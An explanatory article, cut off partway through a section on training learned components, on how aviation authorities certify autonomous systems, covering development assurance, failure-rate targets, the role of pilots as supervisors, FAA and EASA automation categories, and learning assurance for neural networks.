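# Certifying autonomous systems with unpredictable components, and the role of human operators in assurance

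## What certification asks of equipment, software and people

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, a person or an organisation meets the rules for a stated use. Authorities certify aircraft, pilots, medical devices and railway signals so that the public can rely on things that almost nobody outside the process could check. Assurance is the justified confidence behind such a finding, and also the work that produces it. Most of today's methods were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers can predict and compare with a written requirement, with trained people handling whatever the designers had not foreseen. Autonomous systems are harder to certify this way because they contain components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and because they take over tasks that people used to perform.

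Commercial aviation has the most developed version of the older arrangement, and an ordinary passenger flight shows how it works.

### Three approvals behind one flight

Before an airliner carries passengers, an aviation authority has approved its design, licensed its pilots and given the airline permission to operate.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how a manufacturer obtains a type certificate, which is the approval of an aircraft's design. The authority and the manufacturer first agree on the certification basis, which consists of the applicable regulations and special conditions for anything they do not cover. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a plan for showing that the aircraft meets that basis. In the United States the authority certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software alone, because many hazards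 have come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, false signals from the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, led to the wing's leading-edge slats retracting during take-off.

Pilots are licensed on a different kind of evidence. Candidates log flying hours (normally 1,500 for an airline pilot in the United States), take written exams, pass a medical examination and fly with an examiner. They need a further qualification for each type of large aircraft, and they return to the simulator regularly for checks that include engine failures and other emergencies. The examiner sees a few hours of flying and infers how the candidate will cope with situations that aren't in any syllabus.

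Finally, the airline must satisfy the authority that its manuals, training, maintenance and management are adequate. After approving the airline, the authority keeps inspecting it and can suspend the approval.

According to *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015), equipment certification establishes that an aircraft is "safe to fly", while flight procedures and operating rules ensure that it is "flown safely". The pilot's decisions fall under the procedures and rules, outside equipment certification.

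### Hardware and the one-in-a-billion target

Engineers can measure how often parts fail, as when a solder joint cracks or a pump wears out, and they use these rates in an aircraft's safety analysis. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the method for large aircraft in the United States. The manufacturer identifies the aircraft's failure conditions, meaning the effects that one or more failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it, and grades each by severity. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer. An FAA rule issued the same month, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria across aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines.

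| Severity of the failure condition | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
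| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British certifiers took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. That left a budget of one per ten million hours for all system faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the certifiers assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

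10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Rushby derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If none of a hundred possible catastrophes is to happen in that time, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Modern fleets are far larger and fly more, so neither derivation describes them well. The FAA has kept the figure because safety in service has remained acceptable, and it treats the number as an aid to judgement. A manufacturer that calculates 10⁻⁹ for a failure has still not complied if experience shows that the failure can happen.

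No flight-test programme could measure a rate this low, so manufacturers have to calculate it, and they rely on redundancy to reach the required figure. Suppose that a flight-control computer has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a one-hour flight. If failures are independent, the probability that two computers both fail is 10⁻⁸, and the probability that three all fail is 10⁻¹². But if all three share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the probability of losing them all is about 10⁻⁶, and the third computer adds almost no protection. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is.

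Hidden failures also make the calculation wrong, because a backup that has already failed unnoticed offers no protection. Where designers cannot eliminate a dangerous hidden failure, one acceptable approach is to keep its rate multiplied by the time it could go undetected below one in a thousand. With this approach, the computer in the example would need a check at least every ten hours.

### Software and the development assurance level

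Extra computers do little to protect against a software error, because identical computers running the same program on the same data will hit the same bug at the same moment. Rushby explains in *High-Assurance SW* that a bug that causes a failure will cause it again whenever similar circumstances recur, but those circumstances occur at random. Software can therefore have a failure rate in principle, but that rate is hard to determine. In *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the forerunner of the present guidance, the FAA judged it not feasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after development and testing.

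For software, regulators ask for development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously engineers specified, built and checked it. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, explain that hardware items receive acceptable failure probabilities, while software items receive development assurance levels. They also note that a United States military authority may knowingly accept the risk of software that falls short of the required rigour, whereas a civil applicant with such software may get no certificate.

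Most of the civil work follows two industry documents, ARP4754 and DO-178C. Under ARP4754, engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, such as slow down on the runway, and work out how each function could fail and how serious the failure would be. They then divide the functions among systems, and the systems into hardware and software items, each with its own requirements and level. DO-178C covers the software items. Its first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that a software item's level depends on the worst effect its anomalous behaviour could have on the aircraft.

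Each level has a list of objectives, and the counts in the table above come from Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini's *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*. Developers must meet the objectives but can choose how. They must write plans and requirements, trace each requirement up to the system's needs and down to code and tests, review the results, and keep strict control of versions. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do some of the checks.

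Under one Level A objective, testers write tests from the requirements alone, then measure what those tests exercised in the code. Every decision must have come out both true and false, and each condition within a decision must have changed the outcome by itself. If spoilers deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one false in turn. Rushby points out that the objective also forces the requirements to be detailed, because tests written from vague requirements will not reach every branch, and that it exposes code that no requirement accounts for.

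The same division between numerical targets for hardware failures and process requirements for software exists outside aviation. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry and the basis for the main road vehicle standard, has four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical target for random hardware failures. For software, it provides graded tables of recommended techniques, which makes it more prescriptive about method than DO-178C.

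There is an oddity in the table's right-hand columns. Extra objectives yield more evidence that software is correct, while the adjacent column demands lower rates of failure, and DO-178C contains no argument that connects the two. Rushby offers one, building on work by Bertolino, Littlewood and Strigini. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Then, for a system that acts on demand:

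P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the first term to 1, assuming that the software has faults, and require enough random testing to bring the second below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers in effect set the second term to 1 and rely entirely on development assurance. On that reading, Level A would have to reduce the chance of any dangerous fault to one in a billion, and Rushby doubts that it does. He estimated from known incidents that recent aircraft software fails perhaps once in ten million hours, or more often. If heavy testing of whole aircraft, for which developers claim no credit, accounts for a factor of a thousand, then Level A reduces the chance that the software is imperfect to only about one in ten thousand. These are rough inferences from a few cases, but they matter to any proposal to copy the method, because the reasons for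 its success in aviation are much less well documented than the success itself.

Rushby found that failures of aircraft software essentially always came from faults in the requirements, not the programming. DO-178C offers least protection against faults of this kind. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* shows that the standard rests on an unstated assumption that correct software is safe, provided others have properly analysed the system's safety and passed down the right requirements. When Rushby wrote, no passenger crash had been ascribed to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software met its requirements, but those requirements let it act on a single faulty sensor, and the safety analysis relied on pilots recognising the problem and stopping it within seconds.

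### How the analysis treats the crew

The safety analysis of equipment refers to pilots throughout but never assigns them a failure rate, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. When a manufacturer's argument depends on the crew noticing a failure and responding, engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists must instead satisfy themselves that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Complex cases may need a simulator trial. Once the specialists are satisfied, the analysis may assume the crew will carry out the response, provided it requires neither exceptional skill nor an excessive workload.

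The safety calculation therefore treats a competent judgement about people as almost certain. This makes sense only because licensing, recurrent checks and the airline's own supervision support it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the United States Congress told the FAA to demand clearer documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times. The 2024 guidance implements that instruction but still contains no error rate for pilots.

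Patchett and colleagues observe that the usual failure analysis is little help with decisions that software makes in place of a pilot, because nobody certified those decisions as equipment while a pilot was making them. An engineer who automates them therefore cannot look up the requirement the pilot was meeting.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

The common statement that autonomous systems are non-deterministic, and that certification requires determinism, can refer to at least four different problems. Each is the loss of one condition that conventional verification, the checking of a system against its stated requirements, depends on. The requirement must be definite enough for a system to pass or fail it, repeated tests must give the same result, engineers must have grounds for believing that the system will handle untested inputs as it handled tested ones, and they must be confident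 that the version in service is the version they tested.

Strictly speaking, a non-deterministic program can give different outputs for identical inputs. Some programs are designed this way, such as language models, which usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw. Others vary because they do arithmetic in parallel. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total: in standard double precision, 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1 when worked from left to right and 0 when the computer adds the last two terms first. A graphics processor that splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units may not add in the same order every time. As a result, a program might pass a test today and fail it tomorrow, and redundant channels that compare their outputs bit by bit may disagree even when all are working correctly. Engineers can often prevent this by fixing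 the random draw and the order of operations, which slows the program somewhat, or they can accept the variation and compare outputs within a tolerance.

A glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, explains that a frozen neural network, one whose training has ended, can be fully deterministic on suitable hardware, so the same image always produces the same answer. But nobody can tell from the design what answer a new image will produce. In a hand-written program, one test can stand for a whole range of inputs because they all follow the same branch, and a reviewer can read what that branch does. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which traces to a requirement. The code around the weights is mostly multiplication and addition, and a handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it, so the coverage measure used at Level A reveals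 almost nothing about how the network will behave. Engineers can still repeat a test, but they can't justify extending its result to untested inputs.

Some systems would also keep learning in service, so the system flying in June would no longer be the one the authority examined in January. FAA guidance calls for at least an assessment of how any modification to a certified aircraft affects the existing safety analysis, and a continuously learning component would need constant reassessment. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (Rivera and Dietrich, 2020) reports that most developers plan to avoid this problem by freezing a version, testing it heavily, certifying it and saving new learning for a later release. The paper presents freezing as the way to deal with "nondeterministic systems" in general. This loose use of the term can hide the fact that freezing stops the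 learning without making the network's response to a new scene any easier to predict.

In the remaining sense of "unpredictable", the problem is a missing requirement, not how the software works. Pilots have a duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and an examiner can judge whether a candidate does so adequately. A software requirement has to specify which aircraft, at what distance, in what visibility and how reliably. Without those details, a tester cannot pass or fail even a conventional program that behaves identically every time.

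Published definitions conflate some of these. In 2021 a summit on certifying autonomy in United States naval aviation adopted terms from the 2020 edition of ASTM F3060, a glossary for light-aircraft standards since revised as ASTM International's *Standard Terminology for Aircraft* (2025). As Costello and Adams describe the terms, a deterministic system follows rules and always produces the same output for a given input. A non-deterministic system has several potential outputs for a single input, relies on observation, and behaves in a way that nobody can predict exactly from the input conditions. A frozen network does not fit cleanly into either class, because it always gives the same output for a given input, as a deterministic system does, but its designers cannot predict that output, as with a non-deterministic one. Reliance on observation does not separate the classes either, since every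 autopilot acts on sensor data.

It is more useful to classify components by what engineers can establish about them, whatever technology they use. Here, a component is near-deterministic if engineers can predict its output closely enough, for every input it is meant to receive, to check it against a requirement. A conventional autopilot qualifies despite small rounding differences. A large vision network does not, even when its weights are frozen, but a small network might if mathematical analysis could bound its output over its whole range of inputs.

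There are four competing positions on how to assure components that fail this test. The first is to extend development assurance to learned components, with added controls, known as learning assurance, on data, training and tests of generalisation. The second is to accept that the component is unpredictable and place it under a simpler, verified monitor that can hand control to a safe fallback. The third is to treat the machine as authorities treat a pilot, examining it, licensing it for limited missions and widening the licence as evidence accumulates. The fourth is for the authority to give a single approval covering the equipment, its operators and the organisation that runs it.

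## What has to be verified when a task moves from a person to a machine

All four positions depend on a statement of what the component should do, but tasks that pilots have always performed often lack one. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) attribute this to conventional engineering's assumption that any trained pilot, driver or operator will behave professionally. No system requirement spells out what professional behaviour involves, so when software takes over the task, its required behaviour is also vague.

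Vague rules can be useful when a person applies them. United States flying rules forbid operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" and tell pilots to keep "well clear" of traffic that has the right of way. The rules set no numerical limit for either, because a licensed pilot interprets them in each situation and is accountable for the interpretation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety arguments about learned components, notes that society may accept leaving such judgements to an accountable human, such as a qualified driver or a clinician. When a learned component takes over, task experts and the component's developers have to set the threshold during design.

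RTCA, the industry body that publishes DO-178C, has defined "well clear" in numbers. Under DO-365, its standard for remotely piloted aircraft, an aircraft in cruising flight is too close to another when the two are within 450 feet vertically, on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and about 35 seconds or less from doing so. A tester can pass or fail equipment against these limits, but the safety of equipment that passes still depends on how well the limits were chosen. According to Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, the standard also requires an instrument clearance for every flight, rules out visual approaches, and allows only a missed approach when a conflict arises near the runway. Martos and Duerksen, whose research the FAA funded but has not adopted as policy, consider this too restrictive. The restrictions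 do make the requirement easier to write, because they leave out much of what pilots do every day.

### Avoiding other aircraft in the FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate tasks rather than aircraft. The term "autonomous aircraft" is too broad for setting requirements, because an aircraft may steer itself while the pilot still handles the radio. The framework therefore classifies each automated task by what the pilot must do and can still do.

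| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

The FAA offers these categories as a first step and does not specify tests for them. Applying all four to one task, avoiding other aircraft, makes their consequences clearer.

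A traffic display is assistive because it shows where other aircraft are but leaves the pilot to look outside, judge the risk and turn. The manufacturer has to show that the displayed positions are accurate and recent, and that the pilot can tell when the display has failed, because a frozen display that shows no traffic is more dangerous than a blank one. Because the display shows only the aircraft that its receivers pick up, the pilot's licence must still cover the whole task, and training has to discourage pilots from watching the screen instead of looking outside.

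With supervised automation, the equipment detects the conflict and flies the avoiding manoeuvre while the pilot watches. Some Airbus airliners already do this with the climbs and descents that their collision-warning system commands. The manufacturer has to show that the equipment usually responds correctly, and that a pilot can recognise when it hasn't and take over in time. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each are 30 seconds from collision when they are two nautical miles apart. Suppose the equipment should turn with 20 seconds left. A long-standing FAA estimate allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, react and get the aircraft turning. A supervising pilot who has not yet seen the other aircraft therefore has at most 7.5 seconds to conclude that the automatic turn is not coming.

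The supervisor also needs a source of information other than the equipment. A remote pilot who sees traffic only through the equipment's sensors cannot notice an aircraft that those sensors missed. An examiner now has to test the pilot on two skills, avoiding traffic and monitoring a machine that avoids traffic.

Alternative automation performs a task without supervision in some conditions, for example only in airspace where every aircraft carries a transponder, and the pilot performs the task everywhere else. Because nobody supervises the equipment while it is operating, the evidence about it cannot assume that a pilot will step in if it fails. The evidence must also show that the equipment can detect when it is about to leave its approved conditions and give the pilot enough time to resume the task. The pilot still needs the complete skill but gets less practice, and the FAA warns that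 proficiency depends on how often a pilot performs a task.

If the automation is autonomous, the pilot has no means of performing the task. The FAA's definition requires appropriate behaviour in "all possible operational conditions", because nobody can intervene. For collision avoidance, those conditions include gliders and balloons without transponders, conflicts with two aircraft at once, and pilots who break the right-of-way rules. In principle the authority could then drop the skill from the pilot's training, although the pilot would still have to deal with the fuel, the route and the passengers after an unexpected turn. The FAA says there is currently no method for determining which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need.

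Martos and Duerksen explain that partial automation can add to training, because pilots who use an autopilot for instrument approaches must learn to fly the approach by hand, to set up the autopilot, and to recognise when it is malfunctioning. Pilots can stop learning the manual skill only when the equipment is reliable enough to be the sole means of flying the approach. For a highly automated aircraft, they estimate that the most time-consuming parts of training would fall from 48 hours to 13 on the ground and from 80 hours to 11 in the air.

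In a simulator trial, three licensed pilots flew an aircraft with automation much like today's, and three people who had never flown used a version that handled system failures by itself. The non-pilots flew more safely and more precisely. This is some evidence that good automation reduces the skill a person needs on an ordinary flight with planned failures. The trial had only six people and one flight profile, so it provides no evidence about how often the automation itself would fail.

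### How the European levels differ

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of artificial intelligence in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 3 is the newest part of the agency's technical guidance, added in a draft released for comment in June 2026. The draft covers operations where the human is present remotely or not at all.

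EASA's Level 1 roughly corresponds to the FAA's assistive automation, Level 2 to supervised automation, and Level 3 to both alternative and autonomous automation. However, the schemes have different purposes. EASA's applies only to artificial intelligence, whereas the FAA's also covers conventional autopilots. EASA groups systems by how they relate to their users, and the FAA groups them by whether the pilot must monitor the system and whether the pilot can take over. For example, a remote pilot with working controls and one with only a screen could both be overseeing Level 3 systems, but under the FAA's scheme the first system could be alternative and the second autonomous. The autonomous system would require much stronger evidence about the machine. EASA's guidance also refers to "human-AI teaming", while the FAA advises against the word "teaming" because automation is a tool and not a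 person.

### What a licence covers and what it assumes

Neither scheme specifies what the task consists of. Fisher and colleagues suggest finding out by studying how authorities license the people who do it now. They look at the skills examiners test, the abilities everyone assumes, the relevant laws, and the controls people use.

The skills that people are already tested on are the easiest to identify, but the same tests may not work for software. A written exam is informative about people because their memory is limited, so they need some understanding of the subject to answer the questions. A program could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them. Examiners would have to test it in scenarios that require the knowledge, for example by issuing a notice that a runway has closed and checking whether the flight plan changes. Simulation can test physical skills, such as the series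 of fine adjustments in a landing. Some requirements do not apply to the machine, such as landing skills for an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude, or checks for human traits like egotism.

The abilities that examiners assume in a person, but cannot assume in software, are harder to list. Nobody tests whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. Pilots can recognise some unfamiliar sounds and vibrations as bad. Authorities also generally rely on a pilot's wish to stay alive. That assumption can fail, as it did in 2015 when a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner, killing all 150 people on board.

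Fisher and colleagues give the example of an aircraft losing a wing. A human pilot would notice, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, and there may be no sensor for it. An automatic system might detect only the instability and choose manoeuvres that need both wings. They also cite a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

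People also understand what a task is for. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict between aircraft by keeping them all on the ground. No human controller would consider this a solution, but a developer has to rule it out with a requirement for how much traffic must be allowed to fly.

Designers of cockpits and other workplaces also assumed that the operator would have human hands and reaction times, and would need a moment to understand a situation before taking control. Engineers can build a machine to work the existing controls, add a separate connection for the software, or replace the controls entirely, and each choice creates different requirements. For example, if a switch is safe only because no person could flip it ten times a second, software that operates it needs a speed limit that the original designer never wrote down.

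Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, found many such cases in the United States design rules for small aeroplanes. One rule requires a fire extinguisher that the pilot can reach from the seat, which is no use when there is no one in the cockpit. The rule is meant to ensure that a fire can be put out, and automatic detection and suppression could do that. Other rules require an aircraft to be controllable without exceptional piloting skill, which test pilots have traditionally judged by flying it. With no pilot on board, the manufacturer may have to replace that judgement with measurements and show that they hold throughout the aircraft's operating limits.

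Besides licensing, verification can draw on other human practices, such as crew resource management, the methods airline crews learn for sharing work and checking one another. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used these methods to derive requirements for a software copilot that prepared the aircraft for take-off and landing and responded to selected emergencies, while the pilot kept the final decision. They also wrote formal requirements for the pilot and proved that the pilot and copilot together would meet the safety requirements. The work exposed errors in both the design and the requirements. The proof depends on the pilot behaving as specified, but the formal requirements state that assumption explicitly.

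Fisher and colleagues illustrate their approach with case studies from seven fields. The method gives developers good places to look for missing requirements, but no way to tell when they have found them all. The missing wing became a requirement when someone thought of it, and common sense has no examination syllabus that developers could use to check for other omissions.

### Reactions, rules and principles

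Competent people also know when to break a rule. A driver may cross to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle if the other lane is clear. To handle such cases, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer controls moment-to-moment movement, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air, in normal situations. The principles layer, which corresponds to a pilot's airmanship, covers unusual situations where there is no rule or following the rules would do harm.

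When two aircraft approach each other head-on, the rules of the air require both pilots to turn right. The rules layer selects the turn, and the reactions layer flies it accurately. If there is a mountain on the right, the principles layer has to prioritize avoiding the ground over following the rule.

The division is meant to let engineers use different methods for each layer. They can analyse the reactions layer with the mathematics of feedback control, backed by simulation and flight tests. For the rules layer they can use model checking, in which a program checks every state that a model of the system can reach for violations of a requirement. If the principles are explicit too, engineers can check that the priorities always hold. Otherwise they must rely on test scenarios.

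Explicit reasoning also helps investigators distinguish between violations that look the same from outside. One car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, and another because speeding up was the only way to avoid a crash. A regulator would want the first corrected but might accept the second. However, when Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not permit speeding even to save a life. Developers cannot settle the permitted exceptions by themselves, and these may differ between countries.

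The approach works only for software that has these layers. A single neural network that converts camera images directly into steering commands has no separate set of rules to check. Even in a layered system, a proof about the rules covers only the model that engineers checked. If the cameras miss the oncoming aircraft, the rules layer will not command a turn, even though it is working as specified.

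### What the operating rules assume about the pilot

AC377, a committee of the standards body ASTM International, took a more literal approach to finding hidden assumptions. For *Regulatory Barriers to Autonomy in Aviation* (2022), its members examined each of the 3,171 lines of Part 91, the US general operating and flight rules, to see whether a fully autonomous aircraft could comply with it as written.

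ASTM's *Making Autonomous Flight a Reality* reports that about 85% of the text, some 2,700 lines, presented no barrier. Another 1% was worded acceptably but rested on assumptions that could slow things down in practice. About 10% needed small changes, for instance because it referred to a "person" or "crewmember", or required equipment on board that a remote pilot would not use there. Rules on radio communication imply live speech, so they would exclude a digital link that could carry far more information. Rules on briefing passengers likewise imply that someone talks to them.

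The remaining 4%, or about 130 lines, presented large barriers, most of which came from the definition of the pilot in command. Under the rules, this person is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break any rule in Part 91 as far as necessary, but must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks. David Stevens, one of the lead writers, pointed out that the legal obstacle would disappear if the definition included "an appropriately certified automated system". That change would still leave open what such a system must demonstrate. Stephen Cook, the committee's chair, observed that an authority can ask a pilot "Why did you do that?" and wondered whether it could do the same with an automated system.

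Blanks, Cook and colleagues add in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* that only the pilot in command has this power to break the rules, not the airline or other operating organisation. They suggest that the organisation might specify emergency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, this would move decisions from the principles layer to the rules layer. It could work well for foreseen emergencies, but the existing rule is most valuable in unforeseen ones.

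The 85% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The committee measured whether the wording of the rules would exclude a machine, but a rule that doesn't exclude machines can still be very hard for them to follow. Counting lines also weights every line equally, even though the few lines about the pilot's emergency authority govern what happens when all the others are no longer adequate.

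### The arithmetic of removing the supervisor

Besides doing tasks, people catch the machine's mistakes. In the simplest model:

hazard rate = fault rate × chance that nobody catches the fault

Suppose that a machine makes one dangerous fault in 10,000 hours and its supervisor misses one fault in 100:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

Without the supervisor, every fault gets through. To keep the hazard rate at one in a million hours, the machine must make no more than one fault in a million hours, 100 times fewer than before. The required improvement depends only on how often the supervisor missed faults. If the supervisor had missed one fault in ten, the machine would need to make only ten times fewer. The miss rate of one in 100 used here is illustrative, and the real rate has to be measured.

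Cook and colleagues show how the usual safety analysis for small aeroplanes makes a similar adjustment. A failure may count as minor because the pilot can deal with it, and so be allowed once in 1,000 hours. With no pilot to intervene, the same failure could be catastrophic. Its limit would then be once in ten million hours, and the equipment would have to be 10,000 times more reliable. (The limits for small aeroplanes can be less strict than those for airliners.) Cook and colleagues use this example to argue against making every target ten times stricter for aircraft without pilots, since the existing method already tightens the right ones. The example also shows how much the original classification relied on the pilot. To meet the same limit on catastrophes, the pilot could fail to deal with at most one in 10,000 of these failures.

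The simple model leaves out the situations in which no component has failed but the designers did not foresee what is happening. The FAA acknowledges that aircraft sometimes meet conditions outside those considered at approval, and that pilots have traditionally provided the resilience to manage them. Equipment analysis starts from a list of failure conditions, so a situation that is on nobody's list has no rate and drops out of the calculation. A fuller model would be:

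hazard rate = (fault rate × share of faults not caught) + (rate of unforeseen situations × share not resolved)

Nobody has good figures for the second part, but an example with invented ones shows why it matters. Suppose that an unforeseen, dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 hours and that the person resolves 99 out of 100. The unresolved situations add 0.1 hazards per million hours to the 1 from uncaught faults, for a total of 1.1. If the machine that is 100 times better replaces the person, its faults again contribute 1 hazard per million hours. But if it can't resolve any unforeseen situations, these contribute 10, and the total rises to 11. Even without any faults, such a machine would be about nine times as dangerous as the old arrangement.

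If a machine could resolve nine out of ten unforeseen situations, perhaps by landing as soon as something looked wrong, those situations would contribute 1 per million hours. To match the original total of 1.1, the machine's own faults could then contribute only 0.1, so it would have to be 1,000 times more reliable than the supervised machine rather than 100 times.

This still understates the case for the machine, because people cause accidents as well as preventing them. Martos and Duerksen cite a figure of about one loss-of-control accident per 100,000 flight hours and argue that an autopilot more reliable than this would make instrument approaches safer. They add that practising manual flying as a backup is itself risky. If the person in the example caused one hazard per 100,000 hours, the supervised arrangement would total 11.1 hazards per million hours, almost the same as the 11 for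 the unsupervised one. But someone who mostly monitors has fewer chances to lose control than someone flying by hand, so accident rates from ordinary flying may not apply. Whether removing the person improves safety therefore depends on the hazards people create and the surprises they resolve, which the equipment's failure rate does not measure.

Developers can reduce surprises by identifying more of the situations the machine must handle. A report for NASA sets out a structured way to list the decision-making functions an aircraft needs, and ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) provides methods of analysis that applicants can use in early discussions with the certifying authority. Engineers can then write a requirement and a test for each situation on the list. According to Cook and colleagues, it is difficult to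 show that the list is complete. Weather, traffic, terrain and failures can combine in an enormous number of ways, and the industry has no agreed guidelines for deciding when a developer has considered enough of them.

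## The case for extending development assurance to learned components

Developers can describe the conditions in which an aircraft's camera system must work, collect examples from those conditions and measure how often a learned component handles them correctly, even though nobody can list every scene the camera will meet. EASA, the University of York's AMLAS, and a joint committee of two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, take the view that an authority can certify a learned component on this basis if its developer controls data, training and testing as strictly as other developers control code.

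SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of their draft standard at an FAA meeting, describes the gap the standard is meant to fill. Existing standards assume that people design software from requirements, but a training algorithm does the detailed design of a neural network from data.

EASA's remedy is learning assurance, which its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) defines as the planned and systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalise, which means performing adequately on inputs that were not in its training data. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft, with ARP4754 covering its systems and DO-178C covering the ordinary software around the network and the code that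 runs the network.

One example is a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is on the right path. EASA has studied visual landing guidance with the company Daedalean, but the figures below are illustrative.

### Operating domain and data

The manufacturer first describes the operating domain of the whole system, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. EASA then asks for a more detailed domain for the learned component. This domain adds properties of the camera image, including brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and can exclude parts of the system's domain where the network performs poorly. The permitted ranges can depend on one another. For example, the greatest distance at which the network must find the runway might shrink as visibility falls.

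A condition left out of this description by mistake will also be missing from every later step. EASA's safeguard is a review by experts in both the aircraft system and the component, who check that the quantities, their ranges and their interactions are correct and complete. The component's requirements must also cover detecting inputs from outside its domain. Some doubt remains even with both measures, because reviewers can miss the same conditions as the writers, and the detector may itself be a learned component.

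The next requirements concern the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and protection against corruption. Developers divide the data into three sets. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights on the training set, developers compare candidate networks on the validation set, and they keep the test set for the final measurement. Labels need particular care because the algorithm treats them as correct. If annotators consistently mark the start of the runway two metres too far along, the network will learn the mistake, and testing will not reveal it if the same people labelled the test set.

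Developers can check that the data are complete by dividing the operating domain into cells and counting the examples in each. If eight quantities describe the domain and each is divided into ten bands, there are 100 million cells, most of which will be empty. EASA's final check on the trained network only requires tests to cover every combination of bands for each pair of quantities. There are 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 2,800 in total. This check could miss a weakness that appears only when a wet runway, a low sun and a steep approach coincide. EASA, citing the European research project MLEAP, concedes that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

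The data must also be representative, with conditions appearing about as often as they do in service. This conflicts with completeness, because if one approach in 200 takes place in haze, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only about 50 hazy ones, too few to learn much about haze. Developers can collect extra hazy images and give them less weight in the overall error rate if they know how common haze is. They can use statistical tests to compare simple quantities in the data, such as altitude, with flight records. This is much harder for images, since nobody can specify every possible background.

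### Training, testing and installation

Before training, developers record the type of network, the training algorithm, the error measure it will minimise, and the performance they expect on each data set. Setting these in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. Developers also have to choose how complex the network should be. A network that is too simple will make systematic errors, while one that is too complex may fit random quirks in its training data and perform worse on new images.

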